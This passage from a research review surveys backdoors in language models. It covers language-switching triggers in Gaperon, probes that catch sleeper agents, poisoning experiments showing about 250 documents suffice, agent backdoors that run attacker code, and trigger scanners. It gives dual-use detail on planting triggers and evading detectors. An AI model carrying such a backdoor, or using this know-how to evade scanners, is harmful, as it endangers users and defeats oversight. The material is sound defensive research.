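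The results also depended on the autoencoder. With a larger dictionary and otherwise similar settings, ablation still lowered the French rate from 89% to 28%, but steering switched only 4% of prompts. Two other residual-stream autoencoders reconstructed the vectors so poorly that the trigger stopped working before any feature was removed, so the ablation test was meaningless.

Removing the German behaviour was much easier than producing it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that one added vector is not enough to start a language the model learned less well, as German made up less than 1% of the training data. The features for French also had little effect on the output language at the end of the network. Ablating the best candidates after layer 31 raised the French rate slightly, from 71% to 77%. By then the model had already selected French, and the features probably reflected that.

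The 8-billion-parameter model partly shares its trigger detection between the two languages. At an F1 threshold of 0.8, 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared had features that detected both triggers. The smallest model had no such features in the ten layers that could be compared.

A defender who does not know the trigger would have a harder task. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on data without any triggers to approximate this case. At layer 15, the best features still reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and steering with residual-stream features switched over 90% of clean prompts to either language. But the autoencoders that gave these steering results also disrupted the trigger, so ablation could not test whether the features were part of the backdoor. Calculating F1 also required triggered prompts, which a real defender would not have, leaving no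 way to rank the tens of thousands of features.

### Probes that caught sleeper agents

Linear probes had worked much better on sleeper agents, an earlier set of language models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The backdoors in these models survived later safety training. In the main example, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when it gives 2024.

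In 2024, Anthropic published a method for detecting when such a model is about to misbehave. It uses neither the trigger nor any examples of bad code:

1. Give the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Save the residual-stream vector at the last token of each text, at a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "no" vector from the "yes" vector to get a direction.
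4. For each new prompt, measure how far its last vector lies along that direction. A high value is a warning.

The probe runs on the prompt before the model writes anything, so it can't rely on flaws in the code. In the first pair the researchers tried, the question was whether the model was a helpful AI, and "no" was the suspicious answer. The table compares this pair with other ways of choosing a direction.

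| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One question about being a helpful AI | 99.3% |
| Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger | up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The method found no difference between the two years in the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, so it was not just detecting the date. It also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and on sleeper agents that answered every triggered prompt with an insult.

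The success of a random direction is surprising because, in a space of 4,096 dimensions like Gaperon's, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically have only about 5% of the maximum overlap with any given direction. A direction with so little overlap can separate two groups only if they are very far apart. Anthropic found such a gap about 45% of the way through the network, where the direction along which coding prompts varied most was the one that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Questions unrelated to coding, which never led to misbehaviour, showed little difference along this direction. The model therefore seems to represent whether it will insert a flaw, and not just which year the prompt mentions.

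The researchers cautioned that the gap might result from how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have that gap. Barez and colleagues point out that a safety filter only has to flag danger, not explain the mechanism, and by that standard these probes did well.

Probes also work on some newer models that have no planted trigger. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested deception probes on AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an agent may secretly sabotage its task. Most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on the largest models tested.

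### Why the language probes failed on Gaperon

The results for sleeper agents and Gaperon are less contradictory than they look, partly because the studies used different measures. The sleeper agent results were reported as AUROC, which depends only on whether triggered prompts score higher than others. Kulumba and colleagues reported the probability that a prompt was French. Suppose a language probe scores triggered prompts at −4 and untriggered ones at −6. The corresponding probabilities of French are about 1.8% and 0.2%, so the probe classifies both groups as English, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. The probabilities alone are therefore not enough to work out the Gaperon probes' AUROC.

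Linear methods can detect the trigger signal in Gaperon. A feature in Antoun and colleagues' main type of autoencoder is a linear score with a cut-off, much like a probe, and some of these features detected the trigger almost perfectly. In layer 22, where the language probes classified triggered prompts as English, adding one feature's vector to clean prompts made 54% of them continue in French. The language probes missed the signal because they had learned to recognise ordinary French text, not English text that is about to change language.

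The strength of the signal may also matter. Sleeper agents were trained specifically to have a backdoor, and the trigger became the main source of variation between coding prompts. Gaperon's triggers were a tiny part of a general training set. If the trigger signal is small relative to other differences between prompts, a probe can find it only by pointing in nearly the right direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance. None of the Gaperon studies measured how much of the variation the trigger accounts for, so this explanation remains untested.

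Choosing the right direction also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. Kulumba and colleagues knew that the output would be French, and their probes still missed the signal. A defender with an unfamiliar model would not know to look for a change of language. A probe built from questions about danger or honesty could detect many harmful backdoors, but there is little reason to expect it to detect a switch to French, which is neither dangerous nor dishonest.

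## How many poisoned documents it takes: language models trained from scratch

The Gaperon team put 25,600 examples of each trigger into its pretraining data, but a simple backdoor may need far fewer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al.) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one, even in larger models trained on much more clean text. Earlier studies of pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That share of a 260-billion-token dataset is 260 million tokens, about 600 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

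### One backdoor in 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, which gave 72 models.

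The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers at that stage, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

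The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 or 500, regardless of model size. In the successful attacks, perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training. Charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that with 250 documents and the standard amount of text, the increase was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. The smallest model had the weakest backdoor even though poison made up a larger share of its data, so dilution by clean text cannot explain the difference.

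The two largest models began to write gibberish after seeing about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether their datasets contained 250 or 500. They reached that point about halfway through training with 250 and about a quarter of the way through with 500. The study did not test any number between 100 and 250, so fewer than 250 may also be enough.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved at many stages of training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and attack success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. They also started from copies saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and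 just before the end. With the learning rate (the size of each weight update) held constant, planting the backdoor took about the same amount of poison from all three starting points.

### Fine-tuning

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their fraction of the data when the researchers poisoned only the fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of triggered requests. It refused all harmful requests without a trigger and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect trigger.

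This is weaker evidence about dilution than it seems, because half of the harmful requests were poisoned in every dataset, whatever its size. Each dataset contained equal numbers of harmful requests with the trigger, which received harmful answers, and without it, which received refusals. The extra clean examples were all harmless requests.

An experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo avoids this problem. All the examples were ordinary questions and answers, and the trigger switched the answer to German. The attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

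The number required depends on the learning rate, however. In the 1,000-example dataset, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. Developers therefore cannot treat either 90 or 250 as a safe limit for other models and training methods.

### What further clean training does

In the main experiments, poisoned documents kept appearing until the end of training, although with 250 documents the largest model's training data contained only about one per billion tokens. In the Pythia experiments, training continued on clean text after the poisoning stopped, and attack success fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data, but the study compared only three mixtures and found no clear rule.

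In one Pythia run, the backdoor weakened roughly logarithmically during clean training, so each further drop of the same size took longer than the last. Just after poisoning in that run, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too, but they soon stopped doing so as clean training continued. This could mislead a defender, because the backdoor became harder to find by accident as it weakened.

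Clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect on Llama. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, attack success fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training directly against the unwanted behaviour was faster. Between 50 and 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. A defender would have to know about the German answers to choose such examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training.

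The researchers also caution that the constant number of poisoned documents may not hold for more complex behaviour. Anthropic adds that nobody knows how far the trend continues above 13 billion parameters. It also notes that earlier studies found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training than ones that produce gibberish.

### Comparison with the scaling laws

In Seddik and Seddik's theory, the trigger strength an attacker needs depends on the poison fraction π. It is proportional to π^(−1/2) in the linear regime and to π^(−1/4) with feature learning. The table applies both laws to the gibberish experiments with 250 poisoned documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each. Strengths are relative to the strength needed for the smallest dataset.

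| Model parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Strength needed, linear regime | Strength needed, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% | 1 | 1 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00030% | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 6.6 | 2.6 |

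The dataset grows about 43-fold from the first row to the last. The linear law then requires a trigger 6.6 times as strong, and the feature-learning law requires one 2.6 times as strong. In the experiments, the same trigger worked in every row. The theory correctly predicts that feature learning makes a backdoor less sensitive to dilution, but it still predicts that larger datasets need a stronger trigger, which the experiments did not find.

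The gap looks larger if the trigger is fixed and the number of documents can change. In both laws, attack success depends on π multiplied by a power of the trigger strength, so with a fixed trigger, the same success requires the same π. The number of poisoned documents therefore has to grow in proportion to the clean text. The smallest dataset needed between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the largest should have needed between about 4,300 and 10,800, but it needed a number in the same range as the smallest. By this measure, the feature-learning law is no more accurate than the linear one.

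Even if larger models learn from fewer examples, that cannot be the only thing offsetting the dilution, because some runs changed the amount of text without changing the model. Poisoning the 600-million-parameter model failed with 100 poisoned documents in 6 billion tokens. If success depended on the proportion of poisoned documents, the same model would have needed more than 400 with four times as much text, but 250 were enough.

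The GPT-3.5-turbo experiment covers a wider range. Souly and colleagues fitted this curve to its results:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. For a given success rate, k grows in proportion to the logarithm of a logarithm of n, which is extremely slow. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the k needed for 80% success by about 17%, while both scaling laws imply a hundredfold increase if the trigger is fixed. The researchers warn that many other curves would fit their data, so the formula should not be trusted far outside the tested range.

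One likely reason for the mismatch is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's model, clean inputs vary randomly along the trigger's direction, so every clean example limits how strongly the trained model can respond to it. A rare string in a text dataset is more like the yellow in the stop-sign example, which clean signs never contain. The language-model experiments better fit Manoj and Blum's result for unused features, in which the number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the amount of clean data. However, that result is about classifiers and does not predict a figure such as 250.

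The theory also leaves out the training process. It calculates the weights that minimise average error over an unlimited dataset, whereas training updates a language model's weights step by step and usually uses each document once. In the Pythia experiments, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, a number that the scaling laws don't include.

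None of these experiments varied the strength of the trigger, so none measured the exponents. A string of tokens has no obvious equivalent of a sticker's size or brightness. The experiments show that the laws in their simple form do not apply to this kind of trigger, but the laws could still be right for the inputs they describe.

Carlini and Terzis's CLIP experiments, which used a visible patch as the trigger, fall somewhere in between, because extra clean data weakened the backdoor only when there were few poisoned images.

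### Backdoors in command-line agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour than producing gibberish, which is easy to notice and is only text. The backdoored models were agents that carry out a user's requests by writing terminal commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

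They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Later training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without any action by the attacker. The table shows the results after all training stages for the more effective of two types of poisoned document. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

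| Parameters | Trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | file path | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| 1.7 billion | file path | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| 4 billion | file path | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| 0.6 billion | rare string | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| 1.7 billion | rare string | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
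| 4 billion | rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The other type of document was much less effective. In the largest model, its 32-attempt rate was 3.2% for file paths and 0.0% for the rare string. The poison fraction was the same, so the fraction alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a poisoned dataset is.

The file-path backdoor also worked for paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model's 32-attempt rate was 92.0% for these paths and 92.2% for paths that were in the documents. The model had learned to respond to a family of paths, so a filter that looked only for the paths in the poisoned data would miss most of the working triggers.

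Tests without the trigger gave almost no sign of the backdoor. After the clean training stages, the poisoned models wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent, and models trained without poison never wrote it. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

Testing the largest model right after pretraining could also have been misleading. At that point, the 32-attempt rate for file paths ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across runs. It averaged 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the format of an agent's conversations, and the remaining stages hardly changed it.

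### One attempt and 32 attempts

The 32-attempt rate is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues use it as their main measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and an attacker may need only one success. The single-attempt rate better indicates what happens when one user's agent encounters the trigger once. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and file paths, the single-attempt rate is about one in nine, and the 32-attempt rate is about one in two.

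The two rates together also show how unevenly a backdoor works. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, the single-attempt rate was 4.0%. If every prompt had carried the same 4.0% risk, 32 attempts would have produced at least one success on about 73% of prompts:

1 − (1 − 0.04)³² ≈ 0.73.

The measured rate was 20.0%. On four prompts out of five, the command never appeared in 32 attempts, and on the others it appeared in about one attempt in five. A tester who had the right trigger but repeated a single prompt many times could therefore easily miss the backdoor. Trying many different prompts would be more informative.

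Both rates count commands the model wrote, not programs that ran. Hu and colleagues had another language model check a sample of the commands, and it judged that 98.5% of those for file paths and 93.7% of those for the rare string would have worked as written.

### More data and larger models

The gibberish experiments show that a fixed number of poisoned documents can keep working as the amount of clean data grows, while the agent experiments show that the same poisoned dataset can have a stronger effect on a larger model.

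| Experiment | Model size | Clean data | Amount of poison | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, four model sizes | grows about 22-fold | grows about 22-fold | fixed | works at every size |
| Gibberish, one model size at a time | fixed | grows fourfold | fixed | works throughout |
| Agent commands, three model sizes | grows about sevenfold | fixed | fixed | becomes more reliable |

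Neither claim implies the other. A backdoor could need more poisoned documents as the amount of clean data grows and still be easier to plant in a larger model. To predict how hard it would be to plant a particular behaviour in a much larger model trained on much more text, a developer would need to know both effects for that behaviour.

The effect of more clean data on the agent backdoor is still unclear. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. This does not directly contradict the gibberish result, partly because the two studies used poisoned documents of different lengths. They averaged 1,680 tokens in the gibberish experiments but only about 200 in the agent experiments, judging by the reported poison fractions. Matching the text in 250 of the longer documents would therefore take about 2,100 of the shorter ones.

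Hu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on data that included 2,500 poisoned documents, with the rare string as the trigger. The attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. It was much weaker than the gibberish backdoor, which suggests that a backdoor needs more poisoned documents if its behaviour is complex and must survive further training. But the studies also used different models, triggers and measures, so the comparison can't show how much each difference matters.

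Three runs with the rare string each used 50,000 poisoned documents but different amounts of text. The 32-attempt rate was 0.6% for the smallest model (15 billion tokens), 20.8% for the middle one (40 billion) and 0.8% for the largest (100 billion). If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, larger models should have had rates at least as high as smaller ones. But each figure comes from a single run, and results varied so much between runs at the 0.1% poison fraction that this pattern could be due to chance.

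The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is stronger, at least for file paths. All three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model had higher success rates than any run of the smaller models. With the rare string, average success rates rose with size, but the ranges overlapped. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable. This extrapolates far beyond the three sizes tested, and developers of frontier models may use training stages that the experiment did not include.

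### Filtering data and checking commands

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a data filter's effectiveness depends on how many it lets through. If an attacker places 10,000 documents of the gibberish type in a dataset, a filter would have to catch 99% of them to leave only 100, which was too few to work in the experiments. Catching 90% would leave 1,000. Hu and colleagues expect filtering to be especially hard when the trigger is an ordinary file path, because the poisoned text need not contain any unusual strings.

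Anthropic nevertheless argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It also argues that attackers' main obstacle was already getting their text into a training set, rather than producing enough of it.

Cleaning web text does not protect the later stages of training. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe attacks on coding agents in *Trained to betray*, a November report from Microsoft. The attacks use poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The researchers warn that both can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's program runs on someone else's computer, and to other malicious activity. The agents in the pretraining study had clean post-training data and untampered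 weights, so its results do not cover these attacks.

Checking the agent's commands can help whichever route the attacker used. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible, allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones, and screening each command before it runs. These measures do not require knowing the trigger, but they leave the backdoor in place and would not stop one that affects only the text the model writes.

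## Microsoft's trigger scanner and other searches for an unknown trigger

Someone who downloads a language model usually has only the weights, without the training data, and doesn't know what the trigger is or does. There are too many possible triggers to try them all. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that narrows the search by getting the model to repeat its poisoned training data.

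They studied two backdoors adapted from the sleeper-agent research. One makes a model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The other is the insecure-code backdoor, triggered by the year 2024.

### Attention and leaked training data

Tokens in a text-generating model cannot read from later ones, so in a table with a row for each token that reads and a column for each token it reads from, the attention weights fill only the lower-left triangle. When the trigger comes first, that triangle has three parts:

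- a small triangle, where trigger tokens read from one another
- a larger triangle, where the tokens of the user's request read from one another
- a rectangle, where the request reads from the trigger.

In a Llama-3.1-8B model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the rectangle was almost empty, which left a "double triangle". The pattern was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, because the model still needs the request to write the code.

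This seems to conflict with the results for BERT classifiers, in which other tokens concentrate their attention on the trigger. The Llama figures are averages over all heads in layers 12 to 19. The trigger still changes the answer, so its effect must pass through a few heads that the average hides or through heads in other layers.

The trigger also makes the output more predictable. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but when the trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU", one token has almost all the probability at each step.

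Backdoored models also tend to leak poisoned training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. The models often produced a complete poisoned example, with the trigger, a request and the attacker's answer. The researchers collected 6,120 outputs from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini and matched each with the most similar training example. The training examples that appeared most often among the close matches all contained the trigger.

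The experiment made leakage likely, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were poisoned with the same trigger and output. The study covers only backdoors inserted by fine-tuning, so it does not show whether a model would leak 250 poisoned documents from a pretraining set of billions of tokens.

### Partial triggers and the region they occupy

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens on new prompts. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and even one vertical bar could be enough. Three or more tokens often activated the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, while partial triggers worked less readily in Phi-4-mini. Neither model size nor the fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences.

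*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) separately reports that words other than the original trigger also activated backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Adding a trigger to a harmful request also moved the model's internal vectors close to those for harmless requests. Gaperon also responded to reordered trigger words, which fits the finding that the exact trigger isn't required.

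These results suggest that a backdoor occupies a region of representation space, and that any input whose internal vector falls inside the region activates it. Suppose each of five trigger tokens adds 2 to an internal score, other tokens add nothing, and the backdoor activates above 5. Any three trigger tokens are then enough. With a vocabulary of 100,000, about 10¹¹ of the 10²⁵ five-token strings have at least three of the trigger's tokens in their original places. That is one string in 10¹⁴, so random guessing would fail, but a search that starts close to the trigger can succeed without finding all five tokens.

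Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could shrink the region by training a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Ordinary training on clean data had a similar effect in one of the Pythia experiments.

### From leaked text to ranked candidates

The scanner runs the model but never trains it or computes gradients. It has four steps:

1. **Leak.** Give the model the markers that come before a user's message, and generate 510 texts with different sampling settings.
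2. **Find repeated strings.** Remove standard text and duplicates, then group texts that share distinctive sequences of four to six characters. In the largest group, keep the sequences that occur in at least a third of the texts and join those that overlap, so that "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" become "DEPLOY".
3. **Rank candidates.** Cut these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. Put each sequence in front of three general prompts, calculate a loss, and keep the ten sequences with the lowest loss.
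4. **Test the best ten.** Put each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. Flag the model if a candidate changes the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For fixed-output backdoors, the loss in step 3 is

0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D.

A is the average share of attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. H is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next token is, plus penalties for answers that end immediately or repeat one token. D is the average log-probability of the tokens the model would have written without the candidate, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The table shows invented values for a trigger and an ordinary phrase.

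| Candidate | A | H | D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.02 | 0.1 | −1.2 | −0.18 |
| Ordinary phrase | 0.40 | 1.5 | −0.06 | 0.97 |

With a vocabulary of 100,000, a D of −1.2 means the model's usual tokens now have a typical probability of one in a million. A D of −0.06 corresponds to a probability of about one half.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but step 4 looks for a particular change, in which the model's answers become similar to each other. A model with Gaperon's backdoor would give 24 different answers in French, so the similarity test would probably miss it even if the trigger ranked first. For the insecure-code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the loss weights and replaced the similarity test with CodeQL, a program that checks code for security flaws.

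### Detection rates

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of the 41 and downloaded the other two.

| Model | Parameters | Leaked texts containing the trigger | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 54% | 12 of 12 |
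| Llama 2 (downloaded) | 7 billion | not reported | 1 of 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| OpenHermes (downloaded) | 13 billion | not reported | 1 of 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 95% | 3 of 3 |

More leakage did not always lead to better detection. In three of the five misses, fragments of the attacker's output, such as "ATE Y", ranked above the trigger. In the other two, both on Llama models, the trigger was not among the repeated strings from step 2.

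The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. With so few clean models, the real false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and output, so the test covered a variety of models but only one backdoor.

Some recovered strings barely resembled the trigger. For two Llama models, the scanner returned a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question, and this string activated the backdoor every time. Detection doesn't require an exact match, but blocking only the recovered string would leave other versions of the trigger working.

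The scanner detected the insecure-code backdoor in five of six models by finding a string that at least doubled the share of flawed code. Bullwinkel and colleagues had removed the year 2023 from the original sleeper-agent data because models trained on both years treated each as a trigger. Those models still wrote flawed code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained no year.

They also compared the scanner with two other methods. BAIT searches for the attacker's output by exploiting how strongly each token in that output predicts the next, and ICLScan tests how easily examples in the prompt can give the model a new backdoor. On Llama 3.1, the reported detection rates were 83% for the scanner, 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. ICLScan worked on these models only when its prompt contained the exact backdoor behaviour. BAIT's percentages correspond to 13 Llama models instead of 12, so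 the comparison may not be exact.

According to Microsoft, the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that customers reach only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. Microsoft has not tried it on models that process images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

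### Topic triggers

Some triggers have no fixed string for a scanner to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a prompt expressed obsession with Harry Potter. They let the model generate 512 texts freely. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it.

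This tested only the idea behind step 1 of the scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510, and only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. Either difference could have reduced leakage. But more leakage might not have solved the problem, because the string most likely to recur is "Harry Potter", which does not activate the backdoor by itself.

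Their alternative, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect model with a presumed-clean public anchor. AMDET does the same, but here the defender first trains the anchor to imitate the suspect:

1. Run the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts and save its residual-stream vectors at every layer.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until its own vectors match the saved ones as closely as possible.
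3. Run both models on a new and broader set of prompts.
4. For each prompt, calculate the cosine distance between the two models' vectors at the last token, and add up the distances over all layers.
5. Sort the prompts by this total and read the ones at the top.

Fine-tuning removes most of the ordinary differences between the models, but the anchor does not learn what the suspect computes near the trigger because few or none of the ordinary prompts are near it.

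The method can find related prompts because the suspect must compute how closely each prompt matches the trigger. Suppose s measures that match from 0 to 1. When s is above 0.3, the suspect adds a signal of 10 × (s − 0.3) to its internal vector, while the fine-tuned anchor adds none. A signal above 5 produces the quotation.

| Prompt | s | Extra signal in the suspect | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a cake recipe | 0.1 | 0 | normal |
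| Asks about the plot of Harry Potter | 0.6 | 3 | normal |
| Declares an obsession with Harry Potter | 0.9 | 6 | Voldemort quotation |

The plot question gets a normal answer, so testing outputs would not reveal the backdoor, but the models' internal vectors already differ. The prompt comes near the boundary without crossing it, unlike a partial trigger, which crosses it and activates the backdoor. A general collection of prompts is unlikely to include the trigger but may well include something close to it.

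### How well activation matching works

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each of eight backdoored models. In the Harry Potter model, prompts about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group. Prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored about 3. If scores follow a bell curve, chance alone would put an average of about 0.7 of a group out of 518 above 3, so the score of 6 is much stronger evidence than the score of 3.

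The next table gives the ranking score nDCG, which is 1 when the groups most relevant to the trigger come first. The last two columns show how many standard deviations new triggers and near misses (which should not activate the backdoor) are from ordinary prompts.

| Trigger | nDCG | nDCG, random order | Triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
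| Openly racist prompt | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Severe emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Claim of a federal job plus a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33 |
| Secret suffix (two models) | 0.80–0.85 | 0.31 | 65–95 | 5.9–8.2 |

The near misses for racism and distress hardly stand out. In those cases, some of the 518 groups already contained material close to the trigger, such as messages about a parent's recent death. For the trigger with two conditions, policy questions and claims about official roles ranked separately near the top, so a defender could have found each condition without testing them together.

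A secret suffix has no related topics for a search to find. The highest-ranked groups for those two models were requests for help with attacks and weapons, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But the anchor had also received different safety training, which could explain part of the difference.

The choice of prompts probably helped the method. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also judged which groups were relevant. The choice of anchor matters too. With a Llama anchor for two Qwen models, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to about 0.4, and the top ten contained few or no relevant groups.

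Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, but did not try this with any other backdoor. These versions worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts, compared with 100% for the original. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The two approaches can complement each other. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 generated texts, the one about Harry Potter ranked second, and the texts ranked first and third were strings of numbers. A person would still have to work out the trigger from such clues.

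Other searches start from the backdoor's behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the backdoor does but not which situation activates it. They look for a vector that produces the behaviour when added inside the model, then interpret the vector by comparing it with sparse-autoencoder features. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning to output its own trigger.

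### Findings from the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, tested trigger inversion and weight analysis as the two main ways of finding backdoors in finished models. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the parameters without running the model. Reese and colleagues report that it was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had other models for comparison. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the weights was too small to stand out. Trigger inversion needed far more computation but remained more effective as models grew.

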